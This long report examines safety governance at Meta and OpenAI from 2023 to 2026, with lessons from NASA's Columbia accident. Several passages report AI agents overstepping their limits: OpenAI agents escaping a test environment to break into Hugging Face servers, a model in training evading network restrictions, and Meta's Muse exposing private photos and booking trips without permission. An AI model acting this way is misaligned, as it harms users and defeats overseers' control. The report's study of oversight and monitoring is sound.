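New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, accusing it of exposing children to sexual exploitation and other harms. Filings in the case quote messages from Meta's safety staff about AI companions, chatbots that play a character such as a friend or a romantic partner. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, objected to romantic companions for adults that posed as minors. He did not think creating and marketing them was "advisable or defensible", according to DZRH's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex talking chatbots for minors*. Antigone Davis, Meta's global safety head, agreed that safety staff should push to stop adults from creating such characters.

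In a filing quoted in Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots*, the state alleges that Zuckerberg led Meta to reject its safety staff's advice, and that the company left children without adequate protection from sexual conversations with its chatbots. The evidence about Zuckerberg includes a summary of a February 2024 meeting, where he reportedly wanted to present the company's approach in terms of "choice and non-censorship", a phrase quoted in The Western Journal's *Disastrous court docs show Zuckerberg knowingly drove forward AI*. Someone else wrote the summary, and it concerns how Meta should explain its policy, so by itself it does not show that he rejected the specific limit that Sinha and Davis wanted.

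Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused New Mexico's attorney general of "cherry-picking documents" to give a false picture. A plaintiff has reason to quote the most damaging messages, but Meta could correct a selective record by releasing more documents. The state complained that the company was refusing to hand over all its internal records about chatbots. Meta's lawyers considered the disputed documents irrelevant and outside the scope of an earlier court order, according to Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*.

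If the state's account is right, embedding safety staff in product teams is unlikely to explain the outcome. Sinha and Davis held senior safety posts, apparently outside the product groups, and they put their objections in writing. A separate safety department can raise a concern with a company's leaders and still be overruled by the chief executive.

### The rules that allowed romantic talk with children

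In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, told staff and contractors what behavior to accept when building and training the company's chatbots. Its rules permitted a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child and to comment on a child's attractiveness, though they prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules, according to Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), which carries the Reuters report.

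Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and, after Reuters asked about it, removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt or engage in romantic roleplay with children. Stone called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, which already prohibited sexualized content about minors. He admitted that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. The passages seem unlikely to have been a slip, because somebody had drawn careful distinctions between acceptable and unacceptable remarks about children. More likely, several departments read the rules and either missed the problem or accepted it.

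The chief ethicist approved the rules, which suggests that leaving specialists out of the review was not the main problem. The ethicist may have objected to some passages and accepted a compromise, or may have reviewed only part of a very long document. It is unclear from Reuters' account whether either happened, or whether former Responsible AI staff saw the rules.

One passage in the rules let Meta AI write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, as an exception to a general ban on hate speech. Members of the old Responsible AI team knew this subject well and would have been good people to ask about the exception, though they could probably only have advised against it. Meta declined to comment on the passage. Stone said the company had not revised some of the other passages Reuters had flagged.

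Senator Edward Markey was angry that Meta had waited for reporters to find the passages before removing them. In his office's *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, he wrote that the company "fundamentally has no regard for child safety". The delay supports a narrower complaint, that Meta's internal checks failed to remove the passages before reporters found them. Some people at Meta did care about child safety, since Sinha and Davis had argued for limits on related chatbots the year before. Markey had also sent Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, questions about chatbots in September 2023, two months before the company broke up its central Responsible AI team.

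Meta later added rules for teenagers' use of its chatbots, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. By then the subject had become a public scandal, so outside pressure explains the timing better than any reorganization does.

### What the New Mexico case changed

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misrepresented how safe Facebook and Instagram were for young people. It counted 75,000 violations, each with the maximum penalty of $5,000, totaling $375 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta*. In August, after a second trial in the same case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million, mostly to treat the harm done to young people, and imposed changes that last five years.

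Two of the court-ordered changes concern chatbots. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that Meta must prevent children in the state from having romantic or sexualized interactions with them. It must also prevent adults in the state from using its chatbots to simulate or discuss a sexualized interaction with a child. This second requirement resembles what Sinha and Davis, of Meta's safety staff, had supported two and a half years earlier, although it applies only in New Mexico. Meta said it would appeal, and Attorney General Raúl Torrez expected that to take "months, if not years", according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026).

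The jury considered what Meta had told the public, and the judge considered the effects of its platforms. Neither ruling depended on whether Zuckerberg had overruled his safety staff, so the state's win does not prove every claim it made about who decided what inside the company.

Judge Biedscheid repeatedly cited the First Amendment and Section 230, a 1996 law that protects platforms from liability for what their users publish. He said they prevented him from ordering Meta to change its algorithm or restrict features such as endless scrolling. Meta's Responsible AI team had started out studying those algorithms. Courts may be able to make up for weak internal oversight of chatbots and children, but safety staff inside the company could still work on how posts are ranked, which this judge said he could not order Meta to change.

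### From human reviewers to an "instant decision"

Some people at Meta did have authority over launches, but they worked in risk review, not on the Responsible AI team. For years, human assessors had to approve product and feature updates before the company could send them to its billions of users, according to *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for NPR, the US public radio network. They checked whether an update might violate privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content.

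In the spring of 2025, Meta began automating these reviews. According to internal documents that NPR obtained, it planned to automate up to 90% of all risk assessments. A product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies the risks and sets requirements. Before the launch, the team itself confirms that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, for example when the risks are new or the team wants more feedback, but they no longer do so by default. The product team usually decides whether to request a human review.

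Before the change, a team had to convince an assessor before it could launch, but now someone on the team has to find a reason to delay their own launch. Meta judges its product teams partly on how fast they launch. Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritize privacy. He added that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

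Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that human experts would still handle new and complex problems, and that it audited the decisions its AI made. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* reports that Meta also pointed to the more than $8 billion it had invested in its privacy program. But the documents showed that Meta was considering automation in AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. It may not have gone ahead, and some updates in those areas are presumably trivial. Still, if up to 90% of reviews are classed as low-risk, a lot depends on who classifies them.

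There is a reasonable case for the new system. Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) that the company conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year and that experts often spent hours collecting information and completing forms before a review could begin. The AI system now fills in much of the paperwork, checks proposals against laws and policies, and looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code. Checking for problems this early is one of the main benefits that supporters of embedding hope for, and software can do it for every product team at once.

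Protti also writes that in most cases the AI makes a first pass and experts double-check it for accuracy. He does not make clear whether an expert looks at every project before launch or at a sample of them later. He gives no figures for the problems the system has caught or missed, so readers cannot check his claim of "dramatically better outcomes".

Auditing a sample of automated reviews might not be enough. Suppose Meta carries out 20,000 reviews a year and automates 90% of them. People would do the other 2,000, and may well have more time for the difficult ones. If the AI system wrongly approves 1% of the 18,000 it handles, 180 projects go ahead with a risk that a good reviewer would have caught. An audit of a random 5% would find about nine of these. Meta could use them to estimate the error rate and improve the system, but unless the audit happened before launch, all 180 would already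 have reached users. Human reviewers make mistakes too, so Meta would need to compare this figure with the number of bad projects the old process let through.

In October 2025 Meta dismissed more than 100 people from its risk organization, according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025), which cites the New York Times. Most of them had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. In a memo to staff, quoted in Srivastava's *Meta to replace manual reviews with automation in new restructuring move*, Protti credited automation with "significant progress" in managing risk and complying with regulations.

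By automating the reviews, Meta gave product teams more of the decision, but there is no sign that it gave them specialists to help make it, so this isn't embedding in the usual sense. The change didn't obviously result from the 2023 break-up either. The reviews belonged to a different part of the company, and NPR linked the change to competition from rivals such as TikTok and OpenAI, and to Meta's wider move toward looser rules on speech. In both cases, though, Meta preferred to have safety decisions made nearer the product. With the reviews, unlike with Responsible AI, there is good evidence that safety staff lost the power to hold up a launch.

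The law has preserved some of the old arrangement. Decisions about products and data in the European Union, where rules on platforms are stricter, were to stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland. In the United States, an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has required privacy reviews since 2012, but it evidently did not require that people conduct most of them.

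### The delay of Muse

Muse can send emails, make payments and book travel through the apps a user connects to it. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026, after postponing an April release to make it more secure. Vishal Shah, the vice president of AI products, said Muse now met Meta's minimum requirements for safety, security, privacy and performance, according to *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

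A week later, after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development, Zuckerberg used the delay to argue that each lab could set a safe pace for itself. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), he wrote that Meta had held Muse back for several months "as part of our day-to-day work". Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) identifies Muse as the personal agent, which fits Shah's account, though some reports of the post call it a model.

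This delay is the best evidence that safety concerns could change a launch at Meta after 2023. The company waited about five months even though Muse was central to Zuckerberg's plans. Supporters of embedding would also expect such a delay if the people building a product treated safety as part of their own job. But neither Shah nor Zuckerberg said who had asked for it, or whether anyone below the chief executive could have insisted on it. Performance was also one of the requirements, so Meta may have waited partly because the agent did not yet work well enough.

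Zuckerberg said that labs already have good reasons to be careful, because people will not want agents that ignore their instructions and a lab whose models cause harm faces significant liability. The first reason is persuasive for faults that users notice, but less so for a leak they never hear about. The second depends on the size of the penalty. KRWG's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports that Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, so the $942 million that New Mexico won in total is about 1.6% of one year's profit. Muse's terms of service also hold users responsible for what the agent does.

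Employees were still reporting serious flaws in the week of the launch. In one case, Muse got around its restrictions and exposed a person's private iCloud photos after someone asked it to identify toys in pictures of a child's birthday party. Other testers were delighted, including one who called Muse "the third participant" on a three-week honeymoon. Shah said nobody could promise that the agent would never make a mistake. That is fair, but outsiders can't tell how serious a fault Meta was willing to accept without knowing its minimum requirements.

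The problems continued after the launch. *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, in The Straits Times, reports that by November Reuters had seen more than two dozen internal posts about Muse doing things its users did not want. One employee received bank balances that were not his. Another wrote that the agent had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. A Meta spokesman, Daniel Roberts, called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that in many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts the AI had made the information up, a problem he said the company had already addressed. Reuters could not establish whether the bank balances were real. It is also hard to judge from two dozen posts how often such things happen, since people had downloaded the app more than 10 million times.

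Many of the posts came from a group where employees report problems directly to the team building Muse. Supporters of embedding claim such direct contact between the people who find faults and those who can fix them as one of its advantages. It is less clear what happened to each report. One employee was surprised when Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that she had not connected to Muse. A colleague found that on Android phones Muse had permission by default to read notifications, which can include the text of private messages.

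Reuters then worked with Signal and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of AI, to try to reproduce the problem. On an Android phone, Muse read Signal messages through the notifications. On an Apple laptop, it combined screenshots with tools designed for people with disabilities. An iPhone blocked the same requests. Meta maintained that Muse could enter other apps only with users' explicit permission. Apple effectively closed the laptop route that week by changing its laptop operating system, and Google said it was considering changes to give Android users more control.

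## OpenAI's 2026 merger of safety and research

Meta never disclosed who could have insisted on delaying Muse. OpenAI has published rules on who decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so outsiders can judge its 2026 reorganization a little better. In July the company put its safety and research teams under one vice president. By early October its AI agents had attacked another company, and OpenAI had twice stopped training its most capable models, held back a new model, and fired three safety researchers.

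The merger brought safety staff closer to the people who train models, rather than placing them in product groups. A research leader is probably under less pressure than a product head to meet a launch date, but still wants training to continue. That matters because much of the trouble in 2026 came from models that OpenAI was still training or testing.

### The new reporting line

OpenAI reportedly put its safety teams under Mark Chen, the chief research officer, in the spring of 2026. On 10 July, WIRED reported, based on a memo from Chen to staff, that the teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. She had been head of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter post. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*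 (2026) counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader.

Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. His work covered both alignment and tests for dangerous abilities. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head and reports to Glaese. Heidecke may have left because of the merger, but many senior people were leaving that summer. Axios reports that the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer also left as OpenAI prepared to go public, and that one insider called the departures an overdue clearing-out of weak leaders.

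Chen said it was important to give safety work an "earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. In the memo he also wrote that the demands on safety were growing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner. A faster schedule leaves less time for a late review, which is a reason to involve safety staff earlier. But haste can also make a company impatient with its reviewers, as with Microsoft's Ethics and Society team. Critics cited by The Next Web argue that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product.

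In April 2025, well before the merger, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, an AI industry newsletter, that this was not a very fair description and that the company's safety practices were still rigorous.

### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, its team for catastrophic risks, at the end of July and had described the change as streamlining before the share sale. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

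The two sides disagree less than this suggests. OpenAI said it had separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. All report to Jain. The Financial Times had also reported that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Constantin notes that nobody disputes this arrangement and that it doesn't seem to have cost anyone a job.

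The remaining dispute is whether several specialists with the same boss are still a team. One test is whether anyone below Jain is responsible for all three areas. OpenAI had hired a head of Preparedness earlier in the year, and Engadget reported in July that this person was still there, but the company did not mention the post in its August denial. If the head of Preparedness still sets priorities across the three areas, OpenAI is right in substance. If that job has passed to Jain, she has to do it on top of running the rest of safety.

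This matters for risks that cross subjects. Suppose an agent can break into a laboratory's computers and also understand the research it finds there. The cybersecurity leader might judge the first ability tolerable, and the biology leader the second. The combination could still be dangerous, so someone has to assess the two together.

The merger may not have caused the split. In April 2025, OpenAI told Obsolete that several teams shared its preparedness work. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had earlier started Facebook's Responsible AI team, had just stepped down as head of Preparedness to work on healthcare. The July 2026 change may just have continued that process. Its timing looked bad because OpenAI's agents had carried out a cyberattack only weeks before, but a company could reasonably respond to an attack by making one senior person responsible for cybersecurity.

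### Who can stop a release on paper

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's rules for models that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before releasing a model that might do this, staff test it and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments. The SAG judges whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. Staff describe the safeguards in a separate report, and the SAG then recommends releasing the model, testing it further or improving its safeguards.

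The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. He may accept any remaining risk and may decide without the SAG, which under the rules cannot "filibuster". He or his designee also appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse decisions.

So safety staff have a right to be heard, but no veto. That right has some value because the reports are compulsory, which means a tester who finds a dangerous ability should not need every manager above her to agree before the SAG hears about it. But everyone who judges her finding before it reaches the board owes their position to the company's executives. The board committee offers a more independent check than it did in May 2024, when Altman sat on it. He had left by that September, and Zico Kolter,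 a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

The merger changed who manages the people running the tests and writing the reports, but it did not change these rules. Outsiders know little about the SAG because OpenAI did not name its members in the framework. Sandhini Agarwal chaired it in early 2025, but the chair is supposed to rotate, and she left the company in July 2026.

OpenAI has not kept its published rules up to date. The latest public version of its Preparedness Framework appears to be from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach in May 2026. In August, the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. No replacement seems to have appeared by early December.

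In the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. If a model reached that level in cybersecurity, the company was to halt further development until it had specified good enough safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI rated its new flagship model, Astra, Critical in cybersecurity and began releasing it. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that OpenAI first delayed parts of Astra's development and launch to strengthen its protections. The company may well have set itself a demanding standard, but because the framework update was delayed, outsiders had no updated version to check that standard against.

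### What happened after the merger

| Event in 2026 | Sign that safety concerns prevailed | Other explanations | Role of the July merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | None | Weak isolation of test systems | Almost certainly none; it came too soon |
| Training pause, August | Researchers had to wait for safer systems | Public alarm; rules for Critical models | May have made the pause easier to enforce |
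| Training pause, September | Training and testing stopped for 11 days | A new incident; public scrutiny | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back, September | Test results changed a release | Public scrutiny; an unreliable product | Unclear |
| Three researchers fired, around 1 October | None | OpenAI alleges they mishandled information | Possible, but unproven |

Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, starting the day after WIRED reported the merger. It is very unlikely that a new vice president could have weakened the company's test systems that quickly. An OpenAI agent had already gained unauthorized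 access to an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

The spring move under Chen is harder to rule out as a cause, since safety staff may already have been reporting to research by then. But to blame that move, one would want evidence that safety staff asked for stronger isolation and research leaders refused. No such evidence seems to have become public.

The attack also shows a limit of launch authority. The agents did the damage during a test, with no release pending, so a safety team with an absolute veto over releases would not have stopped them unless it could also stop unsafe tests.

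### The August pause

OpenAI responded by gaining, or at least using, more control over research. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it studied smaller runs. It also stopped research in which its most capable models could run code or use tools with internet access, and let projects restart only after assessing each one, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

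Glaese said researchers would have to wait until their training runs met the new requirements, and however long that took, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads" (quoted in Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). This is some of the best evidence for the merger. A separate head of safety might have had to persuade the head of research to stop, or appeal to Altman. Glaese was responsible for both groups, so she could presumably enforce the requirements herself. The same arrangement would weaken safety under a vice president who cared more about finishing the training run.

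OpenAI acknowledged that the changes caused significant costs and delays to its research. Its wider monitoring also increased the computing power used by the monitored activity by an estimated 20%. This figure is unrelated to the 20% OpenAI promised in 2023 for safety research.

One of the new rules gives safety staff a kind of authority that is rare in these cases. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. At Meta, by contrast, most projects now go ahead without human review unless someone asks for one. OpenAI's rule covers training, testing and some internal use of models, but it does not give safety staff a veto over a launch.

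The pause does not show that safety staff won an argument, because OpenAI had other strong reasons for it. Its agents had just attacked another company, and its leaders faced public alarm. On 7 August it also determined that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities, in which case its framework required safeguards during development. OpenAI said it was tightening its standards more broadly and not just reacting to the attack. Either motive could have led to the same decision under the old structure.

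### The September pause

On 20 September, a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's later account. The August measures had evidently left a gap, but an 11-day halt is a strong response to one limited breach. OpenAI's leaders later said the pause had put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

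Outside pressure is again a plausible explanation. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of safety incidents. At around the same time, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, and said its decision had nothing to do with any incident. Because a competitor also slowed down, it is harder to credit OpenAI's merger for the pause.

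OpenAI has since built what it calls a control room, which can cut off a research project's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if the project has no off switch of its own. This solves the technical part of the problem, but the system's value will also depend on who may give the order and whether they expect to get in trouble for giving it too often.

The company also began to extend its reviews from launches to training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should require structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, already used in the aviation and nuclear industries, which are detailed arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI called this standard aspirational and said it was still working on a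 framework for it. Such a requirement would cover the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened, but it would be a weak check if the leaders who want a training run to continue also approve the argument that it is safe.

### A model held back

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' summary, in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was allowed to do. Since the merger, this is the clearest case of safety testing changing a launch, and it came while OpenAI was competing for customers before its share sale.

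It also fits Chen's promise that safety would have a direct role in launch decisions. Yet the public accounts do not establish whether the SAG recommended holding the model back, or whether executives had already decided. If the SAG advised against release and Altman accepted its advice, the formal process worked as OpenAI intended. If Altman acted first because he feared another scandal, the decision is much weaker evidence of safety staff's influence.

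He had good reason to fear one. The report came eight days after the September breach, and it would have been very risky for OpenAI to sell an agent that exceeded its instructions so soon after its own agents had broken into another company. Customers would also dislike an assistant that took unauthorized actions, so OpenAI's commercial and safety interests coincided. A more revealing case would be a fault that customers were unlikely to notice, in a model that few outsiders were watching.

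### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face attack. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, including the SAG. OpenAI replied publicly the next day.

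Korbak wrote that the head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. He said the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing, even though "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. The Indian Express (2026) reproduces the posts.

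Wang said OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email inbox. According to Financial Express, she said the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. She said she later opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.

Korbak believes the real reason OpenAI dismissed him was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Researchers can often detect misbehavior by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but some model designs make this harder. Balesni was working on the same problem across the company. The researchers denied leaking details of such designs in OpenAI's latest models to The Information. They said Balesni had kept his managers informed and had support from board members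 and executives.

OpenAI said an investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It said there was "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had disclosed in their letter, and denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. It gave no details of the alleged violations, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

Outsiders cannot verify either account. OpenAI may have evidence it cannot publish without exposing confidential information or inviting a lawsuit. The researchers' accounts are more detailed, and Wang volunteered a fact that could count against her, which makes her account somewhat more credible. But people who have just lost their jobs may not know, or may not repeat, everything their employer found. Even if the researchers broke the rules, their warnings could have been well founded.

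After the merger, safety staff who criticized a model's design answered to research leaders, who help choose that design. OpenAI's public reply also came from its research leaders. Critics had predicted this conflict of interest, but it does not prove retaliation. Korbak said he had been raising his concerns for months, so the disagreement may have begun before July. The head of safety also delivered the bad news to him, which does not fit a simple story of researchers removing safety staff over the safety leader's objections.

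The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking, whatever OpenAI's reason for them. The three dismissed employees wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and unsure what they could share with outside experts. OpenAI said that debate was still welcome and that it forgave mistakes made in good faith. It could have reduced the uncertainty without discussing the three cases by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell organizations such as METR.

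### From October to December

David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports published with OpenAI's major launches, resigned in early October. He wrote in an essay for The Atlantic that he had left because the company's culture was broken. Later that month, Aleksander Madry, the first head of Preparedness, returned to OpenAI after leaving in May. He said AI had entered a new phase in which safety had to become a central priority.

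Madry joined the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to work on how the pace of AI progress should affect the company's strategy. A former senior employee told Obsolete in 2025 that Madry was at one point the only person in a safety role with any real power. If so, his return may help safety staff more than the reorganization itself. But OpenAI moved him to other work in 2024 and could do so again.

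The robotics researchers OpenAI moved into its core research group in November also came under Chen. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that the company had concluded its general models could handle robotics without a separate organization, and that Altman was urging staff to drop "side quests". The safety merger may have been part of the same consolidation.

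OpenAI also brought in outside evaluators who do not answer to its managers. In September, Altman had promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but it did not pull back entirely.

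The assessors have less freedom than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

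Apollo's terms for publishing its findings are better. Its team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not to suppress a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* praises the choice of organizations but concludes that the program does not meet Altman's pledge. An assessor who can publish unfavorable findings has a power that OpenAI's own safety staff lack, though none of the four organizations can stop a launch.

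Mowshowitz also wrote that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, whereas ITPro attributed the program to political pressure. OpenAI connected it to a voluntary accord that technology companies had signed at the White House. The same week, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and that OpenAI had a culture of putting growth and rapid development before safety. No court has tested those claims yet, but if many of the incidents date from before July, they would be evidence against OpenAI's earlier arrangements more than against the merger.

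On 1 December, InfoCom reported that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A company would have to prove that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed a limit. Altman and Brockman cited OpenAI's pause as an example of a costly choice that a company now makes without knowing whether its competitors are being as careful.

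OpenAI proposed criteria for passing the first limit that centered on whether people can still monitor how a model works, saying that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Korbak and Balesni had been pressing the company on that problem before it fired them. Pachocki and others at OpenAI had also worked on it, so the two researchers may not have caused the proposal. But OpenAI now wanted the whole industry to meet a requirement much like the one the two researchers had argued for inside the company.

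## What other industries learned from embedding safety and risk staff

OpenAI merged its safety and research teams only in July 2026, and much of what outsiders know about how the merger has gone comes from the company or from people who have left it. Other industries have longer experience with safety staff who answer to the people they check. After disasters at NASA, Boeing and Wells Fargo, investigators read internal documents, interviewed employees and examined who managed the safety or risk staff. BP and Microsoft's security organization changed similar arrangements after their own failures, but there is less evidence on how those changes worked.

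| Organization | Arrangement before | Failure | Remedy | Did the remedy hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | Shuttle program paid for its own safety checks | Loss of Columbia, 2003 | Separate technical authority with its own funding | No later loss, but only 22 more flights |
| Boeing | Many engineers answered to airplane programs | Two 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | All engineers under the chief engineer | Partly; some staff still answered to old managers in 2024 |
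| Wells Fargo | Risk officers answered to business heads | Unauthorized accounts, exposed by 2016 | Most risk staff moved to a central group | Slowly; a regulator limited the bank's growth until 2025 |
| BP | Central safety chief with weaker powers | Deepwater Horizon explosion, 2010 | Central safety unit with staff in each business | Unclear |
| Microsoft security | Central group folded into engineering and legal groups in 2014 | Theft of US officials' email, 2023 | Deputy security chiefs in product groups, under a central chief | Unclear |

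### NASA and the shuttle program

On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke apart as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers assessing the damage asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but program managers had decided early on that the foam was only a maintenance problem and turned them down.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure contributed as much to the accident as the foam that struck the shuttle. NASA's space centers had their own safety offices, and the shuttle program bought services from them. The program's budget therefore determined how much checking it got, and safety staff depended on the program for their livelihoods. The Kennedy Space Center assigned its safety staff to the directorate that prepared shuttles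 for launch. The board thought this made them even more dependent, and that quality inspectors might become too familiar with the people they oversaw.

The Johnson Space Center kept its safety staff in one central organization, but that did not make them independent either. One division chief there represented the center, the shuttle program and NASA headquarters at once. Before each launch he ran a review of safety preparations, where he was supposed to independently assess his own work.

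Safety staff had a good deal of power on paper, but those in the key meetings during Columbia's last flight were largely silent. The headquarters safety office signed the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly, and NASA told the board that any employee could halt an operation. The board attributed the staff's silence to a lack of resources to do detailed analysis themselves. They could either accept the program's conclusions or argue with engineers who almost always had more information. Ruth, the reviewer from the earlier example, would have the same trouble if a launch needed her signature but she relied on the chatbot group to run all the tests.

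NASA had received similar advice before. After the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety office with direct authority over safety work agency-wide. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and safety staff at NASA's centers still got most of their money from the programs they checked. Government auditors objected in 1990, but NASA did not change the funding. In 1999 another review found that the safety organization was still not independent enough. The dependence that the commission had criticized continued for 17 years despite the new office.

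The Columbia accident board wanted a separate technical authority that would own the engineering standards, decide alone whether to waive them, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. The headquarters safety office would take direct control of the shuttle program's safety staff. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

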